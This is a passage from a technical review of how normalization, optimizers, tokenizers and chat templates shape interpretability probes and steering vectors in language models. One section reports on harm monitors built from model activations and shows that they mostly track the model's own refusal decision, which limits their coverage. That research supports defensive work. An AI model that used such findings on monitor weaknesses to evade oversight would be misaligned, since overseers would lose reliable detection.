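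The recent language-model results come mainly from SwiGLU models, including the Qwen models and Llama 3.1. Cammarata's most thorough work is on image models descended from InceptionV1, which originally used ReLU. The essay also reports similar results for language models as large as Kimi K3. inneratom-ai's results include the Gemma 3 family, whose gates use GELU. In all four families of dense models, the share of neurons needed fell as model size increased.

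None of this work trained the same language model with two different activation functions. The 1.7% figure came from GPT-2 XL, which uses GELU without gates, but that model is also much smaller and older than Qwen3-32B, and analysis tools have improved since. The comparison therefore can't show how much SwiGLU helped. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that it is unknown whether the findings apply to companies' models with unpublished architectures, though at least some probably do.

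*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that steering open-weight models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Why the residual stream has special axes anyway

The residual stream has no neurons of this kind, yet a few of its coordinates take extreme values in most trained transformers. The 2023 experiments by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah pointed to the Adam optimizer. Its basic update for each weight is

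step = −η m / (√v + ε)

where m and v are running averages of the weight's gradient and squared gradient, η is the learning rate, and ε is a small constant. Because Adam divides separately for each weight, it is an element-wise function too, applied to gradients instead of activations.

Adam's first step in each coordinate depends almost exactly on the sign of the gradient there, not its size. With learning rate η, a gradient of (1, 0) produces a step of length η. If we rotate that gradient by 45°, to about (0.7, 0.7), the step has size η in both coordinates and a total length of about 1.4η. Plain gradient descent would take steps of equal length in the two cases. Two copies of a model that differ only by a rotation start with identical outputs, but their outputs can therefore diverge if training continues with Adam.

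The learned gains in the normalization layers are another possible cause, since each gain belongs to one coordinate. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) separated the two possible causes in *From Attention to Activation* by training GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. They measured extreme values by kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Kurtosis is about 3 for a bell curve, and in a vector with 768 coordinates it approaches 768 if one coordinate is far larger than all the others.

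All the models in the table use a softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator, which removes most attention sinks. GPT-OSS has a learned term in place of the fixed 1.

| Optimizer | Gains in RMSNorm | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per coordinate | 230.4 | 26.6 |
| Adam | One shared by all | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | One shared by all | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | One shared by all | 5.0 | 25.3 |
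| SGD without momentum | One shared by all | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared by all | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

Removing the separate gains reduced kurtosis under Adam but left it far above 3. RMSProp divides by √v as Adam does but doesn't average the gradient itself, and it also produced extreme values. SGD doesn't divide by √v, with or without momentum, and it nearly eliminated the extreme values. The SGD models trained eight times longer than the others, so their perplexities can't be compared fairly.

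Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's formula and rotates the step back. This removed the extreme values without SGD's slow training, but only when combined with the shared gain and the modified softmax. Kurtosis rose to 380.9 with separate gains and to 323.0 with an ordinary softmax.

Adam is a major cause of high kurtosis, but how much the optimizer matters depends on the architecture. In longer runs with an ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis for tokens after the first from 141.5 to 20.2 in a GPT-2-style model. It made almost no difference in a Llama-style model of the same size (170.0 and 169.5). Changing the softmax as well brought that model's kurtosis down to 6.9.

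He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also found that outliers occur without learned gains. Among the norms they compared, RMSNorm without them gave the highest kurtosis. They attribute the most extreme outliers to combining pre-norm with an optimizer that scales each weight separately.

### Muon and other ways to avoid outliers

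Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It factors the averaged gradient as M = UΣVᵀ and uses UVᵀ as the update, which has equal strength in every direction in which the gradient acts. Rotating M rotates the update in the same way, so Muon favors no coordinate axis.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*, used Muon to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. They also gave RMSNorm a single gain and added a learned projection to spread out large values from the embeddings. Excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. Like Kaul and colleagues, they changed the gains as well as the optimizer, so Muon alone may not have this effect.

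These results seem to conflict with Qiu and colleagues' argument that training needs large values to rescale the other coordinates. However, the modified softmax in Kaul and colleagues' models lets a head produce almost no output, much as a gate does, and Qiu and colleagues found that gated models depend less on large values.

Switching to Muon after pretraining seems to do little to remove activation outliers. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) used Muon to continue training SigLIP2, an image encoder pretrained with AdamW, a common version of Adam, and large outliers remained. In SigLIP2, the largest activations in some layers came almost entirely from the few directions that the preceding weight matrix amplified most, and those directions were already in the weights. The optimizer used in pretraining therefore matters even if a developer later fine-tunes with another.

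A developer can also suppress outliers without changing the architecture or optimizer. *TWEO* adds a term to the training loss and reports that this reduces extreme values from over 10,000 to under 20.

Low kurtosis doesn't prove that a model has no special axes, since features could line up with the coordinates without any extreme values. *Beyond Outliers* also found, across six optimizers and models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, that kurtosis failed to predict how well models performed after quantization (storage at lower numerical precision), even though outliers are known to make quantization harder.

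### The optimizer as a confounder

Experiments by He and colleagues show how the optimizer can reverse a comparison between architectures. They trained 125-million-parameter models with AdamW and with SOAP, which applies Adam's formula in axes computed from recent gradients. Their kurtosis measure has a minimum of 1, so their figures can't be compared with those of Kaul and colleagues.

| Architecture | Kurtosis with AdamW | Kurtosis with SOAP |
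|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Pre-norm with an early form of gated attention | 28.8 | 16.7 |
| Standard norms removed | 12.0 | 1.2 |

Gated attention halves the pre-norm model's kurtosis with AdamW but more than triples it with SOAP. A researcher who tested only one optimizer would miss that the gate can either reduce or increase outliers. The paper does not report how much these figures vary across training runs, but worse models do not explain the SOAP result, because SOAP lowered the perplexity of all three designs.

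An optimizer's settings can matter as much as the choice of optimizer. In a pre-norm model with 7 billion parameters, average kurtosis rose above 600 when Adam's ε was 10⁻⁸. Raising only ε, to 10⁻⁵, kept the peak below 10 but made training noticeably slower.

Optimizer differences complicate comparisons of released models. AdamW is still the most common choice, but *MUON+* (2026) notes that developers now use Muon in production systems such as Kimi and GLM. If a Kimi model has fewer special coordinates than a Llama model, the difference could come from its attention design, its optimizer or both.

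The optimizer may change which features a model learns as well as where they lie. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports systematic differences between features learned with Muon, Adam and SGD when architecture and training budget are the same. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) gives a small example in which two models train on the same images, which contain two clues, a handwritten digit and a marked pixel. The model trained with Muon relied more on the pixel, while the one trained with plain gradient descent relied more on the digit. A probe for either clue could therefore work better on one model than on the other, even though their architectures are identical.

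## Tokenization: the units a model thinks in, and the case of numbers

Normalization, position encoding, activation functions and optimizers affect the vectors a model computes for its tokens. The tokenizer determines how many vectors there are and which piece of text each one belongs to. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "dogs" as an example.

| Tokenizer | Tokens for "dogs" | Vectors per layer |
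|---|---|---|
| Has an entry for "dogs" | dogs | 1 |
| Has entries only for "dog" and "s" | dog, s | 2 |
| Reads single bytes | d, o, g, s | 4 |

If one tokenizer keeps "dogs" as a single token, its embedding has to represent both the animal and the plural. If another splits the word into "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog" but has to combine this with the "s". A token can't attend to later ones, so the vector at "dog" is the same whether or not an "s" follows. A probe for plural nouns that reads the noun's first token could therefore work with the first tokenizer but would fail with the second.

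Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from a sample of text. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new entry. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. Many tokenizers also have separate entries for "hello" with and without a space in front.

Small changes to the text can therefore change every token. When one space is misplaced in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"), the tokenizer of the older model mBERT produces gün, s, ay and ısı, while Llama 3.2's produces gü, ns, ay and ısı. Neither model then has an initial vector for the word meaning "count".

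### How early layers assemble words

When a tokenizer splits a word, the model has to put it back together, a process researchers call detokenization. The idea dates from Anthropic's 2022 work on the SoLU activation function. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), that work found neurons that responded to "Libertarian" although the tokenizer had split it into "Libert" and "arian".

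*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren et al., 2024) tested which layers represent a word as a whole when the tokenizer has split it into several tokens. The researchers took the vector at a word's last token, such as "appiness" in un/h/appiness, and inserted it into a prompt that asked Llama 2 7B to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model repeated the right word in up to 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the split words, no layer's vector produced the right word.

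They also trained a classifier to tell real words from shuffled pieces of words. It reached 89% accuracy at the last token but only 61% at the token before it. This drop is not surprising, since the model has not yet processed the end of the word at that point. A probe applied one token too early can lose most of its signal.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out the mechanism in more detail. They split words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B into two pieces and, near the last layer, compared the vector at the second piece with the vector for the unsplit word by cosine similarity. The result depends on where the word is split. With ad/vanced, the model's predictions nearly matched those for "advanced", but with advance/d it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

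The researchers then paired successful and failed splits that shared one piece and copied activations from the successful run into the failed one. They number the layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer.

| Pair | Similarity to the whole word | Gap closed by layer 1 attention output | Gap closed by layer 1 feed-forward output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same last piece: po/or, err/or | 0.91, 0.48 | 53% | Smaller than for attention |
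| Same first piece: fo/lder, fo/od | 0.94, 0.51 | 1% | 53% |

The similarities are for the example words, and the percentages are averages over more than 6,000 pairs of each kind. These results suggest that attention brings information about the first piece to the second, where the feed-forward block combines the two. Words split into more pieces need more layers. Copying the whole residual stream closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words.

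Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in twelve released models. Models with RoPE did most of the assembly in one to five layers, and models with learned position vectors took five to ten. Size, tokenizer, activation function and training data did not separate the two groups. The proposed explanation is that a head with access to relative position can attend directly to the previous token, while a model with learned positions first has to compute which token that is. Nobody has tested this in a controlled training run, and the models with learned positions also tend to be older.

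At layer 3, then, an SAE may receive mostly assembled words in one model and mostly fragments in another. But the evidence doesn't cover the rare names and technical terms that a tokenizer always splits, because the method needs an unsplit version of each word for comparison.

A linear probe can also detect failed assembly. At layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, it ranked a successful split above a failed one 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% for words in sentences. A probe fitted to isolated words also worked on words in sentences at that layer, but it was much less accurate in deeper layers, where the same vector also contains information from the rest of the sentence.

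### Why chat-template tokens need care

Chat models receive the user's text in a template, with special tokens that mark where the request ends and the reply begins. These tokens are the same for every request, but their activations differ because the tokens attend to the request. Researchers often read them at this point, just before the model starts its reply.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, show how much the exact token position matters. They tested 15 chat models with Latent Guard, a monitor that compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. For each model, they built the monitor from the same 200 prompts at both the last token of the request and the last token of the template.

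To find out what the score measures, they looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. Let π_A be the probability that model A's score is higher for a prompt A refused than for one it answered, and define π_B in the same way. The researchers computed

Π = π_A + π_B − 1

If both scores measure only the request, they rank the prompts in the same order. In that case, a π_A of 0.7 means a π_B of 0.3, and Π is zero, because B answered every prompt that A refused. If each score tracks its own model's decision, Π is positive. The median Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the end of the template. The probability that a model's reply would begin with a typical refusal word, which measures its decision directly, gave 0.45.

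So the same formula mostly measures the request itself at the end of the request, and mostly measures whether the model is about to refuse a few tokens later, at the end of the template. On reworded prompts, with the number of false alarms held equal, the monitor caught 23% of harmful requests at the end of the request and 44% at the end of the template, while the models' own refusals caught 32%. The 44% figure is partly misleading because the researchers identified refusals by searching for set phrases, which missed many. In a sample of 135 harmful requests that this rule counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. A score that tracks whether the model is about to refuse also can't flag a harmful request that the model would readily answer.

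The last template token also differs between models. Qwen3's template ends with an empty thinking block when thinking mode is off, and Gemma 4's ends with an empty thought channel. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that the number of template tokens varies too, which can change the best position for extracting a steering vector. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) adjusted the token index for each model to find the closing parenthesis of a multiple-choice answer, because reading at a fixed index often returned padding or end-of-text tokens.

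### TokSuite and the missing comparison

Released models with different tokenizers usually differ in many other ways, so Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers. They took the tokenizers from models such as GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. Each model has about 1 billion parameters outside its embeddings and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. All the models started from the same weights, and any token that two tokenizers shared started with the same embedding in both models.

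The embedding tables still differ in size, because the vocabularies range from 259 to more than 256,000 entries. The same number of tokens also covers different amounts of text, from about 100 GB with the byte-level ByT5 tokenizer to 471 GB with Gemma 2's. And because existing tokenizers differ in several ways at once, the experiment can't isolate the effect of a single factor such as vocabulary size.

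The researchers measured how much accuracy fell when they altered simple questions with typos, missing accents or unusual formatting. The model with the TokenMonster tokenizer had the smallest average drop, at 17%, while the others lost 22% to 27%. TokenMonster's vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and comes from English text alone. The researchers suspect it helps because it splits a given word in fewer ways. Decorative Unicode letters caused an average drop of 53%, but only 11% with the XGLM tokenizer, which converts them to plain letters before the network processes them.

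Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the fourteen models' activations. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) reuses the models but only scores them on benchmarks. The closest evidence comes from Dang and colleagues, who in 2025 compared two older models, mT5 and ByT5, that share an architecture and training data. Altıntaş and colleagues report that the byte-level ByT5 needed more layers than mT5 to encode information about word forms.

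*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) provides an even larger set of 54 models, each with 1.27 billion parameters, that are identical except for their tokenizers. In all 31 languages, prediction quality varied more between tokenizers than between random seeds. The study also measured only losses and benchmark scores, so how much the activations differ is still unknown.

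One error to avoid in such a comparison is overstating the similarity of models that share a tokenizer, since they can look alike for superficial reasons. *TokenPrint* (2026) translates each model's activations into a list of likely tokens and measures how much the lists overlap between models. Three-quarters of the way through the network, the overlap expected regardless of a prompt's content was 0.068 for models with the same tokenizer and 0.012 for models with different ones.

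It is also hard to tell whether two models are equally good. The usual measure is bits per byte, the total loss divided by the length of the text in bytes. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that this measure favours some tokenizers even if the model has learned nothing. An untrained model that gives equal probability to all 256 bytes scores 8 bits per byte. One that gives equal probability to 65,536 tokens, with an average length of four bytes, scores 16 bits per token, or 4 bits per byte.

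### Models that read bytes

Byte-level models have no learned vocabulary, but they seem to develop something like word units. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a 1-billion-parameter byte model copy strings of English words. In its middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, even when the researchers removed the spaces.

They then averaged the vectors within each short span of bytes and ran some layers on these averages alone, without retraining. Seven of the 28 layers could run this way with little loss in performance. Merging tokens in the same way badly damaged a comparable model with ordinary tokens, but that is a harsher test because four tokens contain much more text than four bytes. The byte model also had a different training schedule and additional embeddings for short byte sequences, so the comparison does not isolate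 the effect of the tokenizer.

The results suggest that a probe for word meaning in a byte model should read the ends of these spans, because an average over all positions would include many bytes from the middle of words. Other designs group bytes within the architecture. *Bolmo* (2025), a family of models that performs about as well as leading token-based ones, pools bytes into patches, runs a large transformer on the patches and converts the results back into bytes. A tool attached to the large transformer reads one vector per patch.

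### Numbers: a periodic pattern that every model learns

Numbers are the best controlled case because researchers know their correct structure and can compare the embeddings with it. The Llama 3 tokenizer has one token for each whole number from 0 to 999. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this tokenizer to train several kinds of model with around 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They examined the embedding e(n) of each number n in two ways.

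The first was a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the embeddings repeat at each period. With N numbers, the power at period T is

‖F(1/T)‖², where F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ_n e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

Every model had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, as did all the released models the researchers checked. Even a plain count of each number in the training text had these spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

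The second was a linear probe that predicts n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T. For T = 10 this is the last digit. The researchers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Kappa multiplied by 100 is 0 for a probe at chance and 100 for a perfect probe. A kappa of 85.4 at T = 10 corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%.

The Transformer scored 85 and the Gated DeltaNet, a linear-attention model, scored 78. The LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, stayed near 0, although its spike at period 10 was larger than the Transformer's.

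### How a spike can exist without a readable remainder

A small example shows how this can happen. Write each number from 0 to 19 as n = r + 2m, where r is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, and m runs from 0 to 9. Give each number a one-dimensional embedding

e(n) = A·r + B·m

At period 2, the Fourier sum adds the embeddings of the even numbers and subtracts those of the odd ones. The terms with m cancel, because every m occurs once with each sign. What remains is −10A, so the power is (10A)²/20 = 5A², whatever the value of B. With A = 1:

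| B | Even numbers | Odd numbers | Power at period 2 | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.45 | 1 to 1.45 | 5 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 to 9 | 1 to 10 | 5 | 55% |

With B = 0.05, a cut-off at 0.7 separates the even numbers from the odd ones. With B = 1, each position from 1 to 9 holds one even and one odd number, and any cut-off between 0 and 10 classifies 11 of the 20 numbers correctly.

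Fu and colleagues prove a general version. In their construction, B is large enough that the embeddings, sorted by size, run through all T remainders in order, K times over. A linear classifier can divide a line into at most T intervals. Each full cycle inside an interval contributes one correct answer out of T, and only the T − 1 boundaries can add a correct answer each. The accuracy is therefore at most

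1/T + (T − 1)/(KT)

For T = 2 and K = 10, this gives the 55% in the table. As K grows, the limit approaches chance, but the spike can be arbitrarily large, depending on A.

The example also shows that Fourier power alone doesn't determine whether a probe can read the remainder. Suppose the model stores r and m in separate coordinates, e(n) = (r, m). The power at every frequency except zero is the same as in the one-dimensional case with B = 1, but a probe with weights (1, 0) is now right every time. A probe needs a direction in which the remainder varies a lot and other things vary little. In the best such direction, the ratio of remainder variation to other variation was about 100 times smaller in the LSTM than in the Transformer.

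The theorem also includes the converse claim that no linear probe can beat chance if the power at period T and its harmonics is zero. This is true of the logistic-regression probes in the study, whose best-fitting weights are then zero, but not of every linear rule. For example, if the numbers 0 to 5 have the embeddings −2, 2, 1, −1, 1 and −1, the power at period 2 is zero, but a rule that labels positive values even and negative values odd is right for four of the six.

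### What architecture and optimizer contribute

The Transformer and Gated DeltaNet scores come from models trained with the Muon optimizer, while the LSTM was trained with AdamW. The full results for n mod 10 allow a fairer comparison. Mamba-2 is a state-space model.

| Architecture | κ with Muon | κ with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
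| LSTM | – | Near 0 |

With AdamW, the LSTM is still far behind, but Mamba-2 now beats the Transformer. The optimizer therefore affects which architecture looks best, and it can also give a model special coordinate axes. The gap between attention and the newer recurrent designs is too small to support strong conclusions.

The LSTM also had only about half as many parameters outside its embeddings, so layer type alone doesn't explain the gap to the other models. In a more direct test, the researchers changed only the LSTM's connections, adding residual ones that gave it a residual stream. Kappa rose from chance to 85 for n mod 2 and to 39 for n mod 10, still below the Transformer's scores of about 96 and 85. Connections that developers normally add to make training easier therefore also changed what a linear probe could read.

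The training text also matters. Fu and colleagues trained the same Transformer with Muon while limiting what it could learn about numbers from the surrounding text.

| Change | κ for n mod 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| Attention limited to windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| No number can attend to another number | 45.0 |
| Attention limited to windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by number sequences from other documents | 28.8 |
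| Each number redrawn at random, with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 hardly changed in any of these models. Number frequencies alone can produce them, so such a spike does not show that a model has learned anything about remainders. The readable structure also seems useful. When the researchers fine-tuned the first and last models in the table on addition, the first learned much faster.

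### How the tokenizer forces the structure in addition

In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Transformers from scratch on nothing but addition. With numbers of up to nine digits, the tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits. To add 734,512 and 481,600, the model has to produce the tokens 1, 216 and 112. The last one comes from 512 + 600 = 1,112, of which only the remainder after division by 1,000 remains in that token. In general, each output token satisfies

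c_i = (a_i + b_i + carry) mod 1000

The model uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output scores, so learning these remainders directly affects the number embeddings. With both Muon and AdamW, the embeddings developed clear spikes, and probes for n mod 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect.

When the numbers and their sum all stayed below 1,000, each fit in one token and no sum wrapped around. In this setting, the probes stayed near chance, and the Fourier patterns varied with the optimizer and the random seed. With AdamW, only one of the two runs learned to add unseen pairs, and it did so suddenly.

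Those two tasks differ in more than tokenization. There are only about 500,000 different sums below 1,000, and the model saw each about a thousand times. A further test used six-digit addition for both models. The model whose tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits developed the periodic structure, while the model whose tokenizer gave most six-digit numbers a single token did not. This test is the closest the study comes to isolating the tokenizer's effect on the embeddings.

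The derivation assumes that the tokenizer groups digits from the right, which real tokenizers may not do. GPT-4's, for example, splits 1337 into 133 and 7. The results also depend on the number base. The probes worked for n mod 3, 5 and 15 in base 15, but did not work at all in base 16. Fu and colleagues attribute this to 10 and 15 being products of two different primes, while 16 is a power of 2.

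### Released models

Longer training seems to remove most of the differences between architectures. Fu and colleagues probed the embeddings of eight released models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. For n mod 10, kappa was at least 99.4 in all of them, including two based on Mamba. Results for other remainders still vary widely between models. For n mod 3, kappa was below zero in GPT-2, 73.7 in Llama 3.2 3B and 99.4 in the similarly sized Mamba-2.8B. For n mod 7, only DeepSeek-V3 did well, with 84.4. The models differ in data, size and tokenizer, so this comparison can't show what causes the variation.

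The researchers also probed numbers of up to six digits, which take two or three tokens, by reading a middle layer at the last token. In the seven models they tested, kappa for n mod 10 was at least 98. The model doesn't have to assemble the number for this, though, because the last token already contains the final digit. The remainder after division by 7 depends on all the digits, and probes for it stayed at chance in every model.

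## Refitting a probe or steering vector on a new model

Researchers who move to a new model usually keep their method and relearn the direction from the new model's activations. If a concept's direction is rotated in the new model, a probe fitted to that model's activations will find the new direction without anyone having to know the rotation.

The training examples determine only the direction of a probe or steering vector. The researcher also has to choose where to read or edit the model and how strongly to steer, and both choices depend on the model's architecture.

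| Setting | What can change it |
|---|---|
| Layer | The number of layers, and how many of them the model needs to assemble split words |
| Reading site | Sandwich normalization, which adds a norm after each block, and state-space layers, which keep some information outside the residual stream |
| Token | The tokenizer and the chat template |
| Scaling | Massive activations, and learned gains that software may fold into the weights |
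| Steering strength | The length of the residual stream, which depends on norm placement and training |

The best layer also depends on what the direction is for. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered five Qwen3 models towards concepts such as Paris. In every model, steering worked best about 80% of the way through the network. This was the latest of the three depths they tried, so the best depth may be even later.

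*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without worked examples in the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector for capitals worked best at around layer 6 or 7 of 32. A function vector probably has to be added early so that later layers can carry out the task.

### How far a vector turns an activation

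Suppose a steering vector has length 10 and is at right angles to the activation. Adding it turns an activation of length 20 by arctan(10/20), or 27°, but turns one of length 280 by only arctan(10/280), or 2°. In a pre-norm model, the next block receives the activation's direction but not its length, so the vector changes that block's input much less in the second case.

Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the strength relative to the activation's length:

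h' = h + c‖h‖ v/‖v‖

If θ is the angle between h and v before steering, the cosine of the angle afterwards is

(cos θ + c) / √(1 + 2c cos θ + c²)

The activation's length cancels out, so with c = 0.5 and a starting angle of 90°, both activations in the example turn by 27°. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) used this formula on a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, because the same raw strength could have a negligible effect on one model and overwhelm another.

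Nadaf's measurements show how large the differences between models can be. Each function vector is the average activation on 15 prompts with worked examples minus the average on 15 prompts without them. Their mean lengths were:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 283.1 | 277.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 16.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 9.7 | 12.6 |

These are the lengths of the vectors, not of the activations. But a difference between two averages grows if all the activations grow, so Gemma 2's activations are probably much longer too. Nadaf suggests that normalization, width and depth explain the gap, but did not test this. Gemma 2's sandwich normalization limits what each block adds to the residual stream, but the learned gains set that limit and can make it large.

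### One length per layer or one per token

A researcher who sets steering strength relative to activation length can use the average length at a layer or measure each token separately. In many models the choice hardly matters for the last token of a prompt. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of the last token's activation varied by only 2.5% to 7.3% around the layer average in four models.

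Gemma 2 seems to be an exception. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured the same variation three-quarters of the way through seven models and found 6.0% to 8.8% in the six Llama and Qwen models but 52.7% in Gemma 2 9B. A steering strength based on the layer average would therefore be too weak for some Gemma activations and too strong for others.

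Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that Gemma's normalization causes the difference, but they tested only one Gemma model and did not vary its norms. The variation also depended heavily on the type of text, at 17% on biomedical questions and 88% on scientific papers.

Measuring each token separately can also steer attention sinks as much as ordinary tokens. When Aparin and Gaintseva included every prompt token, the variation rose to between 100% and 479%, mainly because the first tokens' activations have unusual lengths. If an attention sink's activation is 50 times as long as an ordinary token's, the relative formula adds a vector 50 times as long to it and turns both equally far. A fixed raw strength would leave the sink almost unchanged. Steering only newly generated tokens avoids this problem.

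### Choosing a strength

Using relative strengths reduces the differences between models, but the best values still aren't interchangeable. When Xenos and colleagues steered towards truthful answers with a difference of averages, the best value of c was 0.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.6 for Qwen3 8B and 0.4 for Gemma 2 9B. These values are much closer together than the vector lengths in the table above.

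The best steering strength also varies within a model. With a more elaborate method that filters out unrelated variation, the best strength for Gemma was 0.4 on one part of the truthfulness data and 0.8 on the other. For Llama with the simple method, the best strength ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 across 50 other concepts, though some of the lowest values may come from concepts for which steering never worked.

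Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, show that normalization also determines what happens at extreme strengths. If someone adds αv partway through a pre-norm model, the final residual stream is

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) collects the changes in what later blocks add. Those blocks receive normalized inputs, so R(α) stays within a fixed limit however large α becomes. Eventually αv dominates the sum. The final norm discards its length, and the model's scores approach Norm(v) times the unembedding matrix. The prompt no longer affects them at all. By the same reasoning, a DynamicTanh model would approach a limit that depends only on the signs of v's coordinates, because tanh levels off at −1 and 1.

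When the steering strength α is small, the increase in loss grows with α², so doubling α roughly quadruples it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved this for a simplified model. In eleven real models, they found that the loss also rose quadratically at first, then levelled off.

They suggest a two-step search that a researcher can repeat on any model. The researcher first finds the steering strength at which the output collapses onto a few tokens or stops depending on the prompt. They then look below that point for the strength that expresses the concept most while keeping the increase in loss within a chosen limit.

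### Does steering work better in larger models?

Poorly matched settings can make models appear to differ. Wu and colleagues audited 17 released models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. In a simple set-up, they added an unscaled difference vector at the same raw strength and relative depth in each model, then measured the probability of the concept's first token. Steering seemed to get steadily stronger with size across the five Qwen3 models.

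But the steering strength differed between models. The unscaled vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, and this ratio did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

For a fairer test, Wu and colleagues used relative strengths and 24 concepts in matched pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo. They measured how much each direction raised the log-probability of words for its own concept compared with words for its partner. A concept passed if its direction raised this difference, its partner's direction lowered it, and random directions had no such effect. They chose the layer and strength using some concepts and scored the others.

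| Model | Pass rate, fixed settings | Pass rate, chosen settings | Average effect, chosen settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | +9.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | +17.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | +6.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | +13.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | +13.1 |

The fixed settings were two-thirds of the way through the network and c = 1. That column alone is weak evidence that larger models are harder to steer, because it seems to cover only eight concepts, so one concept would change a pass rate by 12.5 percentage points. With chosen settings, the 95% confidence intervals for all five pass rates were above chance.

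The average effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73), so the apparent trend was no longer statistically significant. Correcting any one of the raw strengths, the fixed settings or the first-token measure was enough to remove it.

Size may still have an effect. With raw strengths, fixed settings and the paired measure, the slope was +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62, so the fairer settings did not produce a smaller slope. Wu and colleagues say the test could have missed a moderate increase.

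Their main interval also accounts only for variation in the choice of concepts, not for differences between separately trained models. An ordinary regression on the five average effects in the table gives an interval from about −3.7 to +4.3, so five models with results this varied are too few to detect a modest trend.

Steering still worked in the largest models, although the search over settings was coarser there. The average effect was +4.5 in Llama 3.1 70B (3.0 to 6.1) and +22.9 in Gemma 2 27B (18.5 to 27.1). The two models differ in many ways, and their tokenizers may split the scored words differently, which could change the size of a log-probability difference. It would therefore be risky to conclude from these results that Gemma's design makes steering easier.

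### What an activation's length contributes

Relative strengths are based on the idea that an activation's direction encodes a concept, rather than its length. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this by fitting three linear probes for each property, one on the full activation, one on the activation rescaled to length 1, and one on the length alone. The table shows the probes' accuracy for truthfulness and for toxicity in online comments, where guessing would give about 50%.

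| Model | Truthfulness: full | Length 1 | Length only | Toxicity: full | Length 1 | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 73.6% | 74.0% | 56.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 48.1% |
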